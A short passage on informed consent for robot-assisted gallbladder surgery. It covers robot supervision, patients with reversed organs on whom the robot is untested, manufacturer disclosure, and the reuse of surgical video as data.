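If a robot will clip or cut, the patient also needs to know which steps it will perform, who will be watching and whether that person can finish the operation. The surgeon should explain that unusual anatomy sometimes appears only during surgery and could lead to an X-ray, open surgery or removal of only part of the gallbladder. It is best to settle this beforehand, because a patient under anaesthetic cannot answer.

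A patient who knows that their organs are reversed should hear whether anyone has tested the robot on anatomy like theirs. At present the answer would be no, and the surgeon should offer a conventional operation. The patient's consent doesn't make an untested robot safer, and it shouldn't excuse a manufacturer that failed to disclose the lack of testing.

These patients also need a fuller explanation of how their data may be reused. They might gladly contribute a video that could help the next patient with reversed organs, but they should know that removing their name may not be enough to hide their identity.
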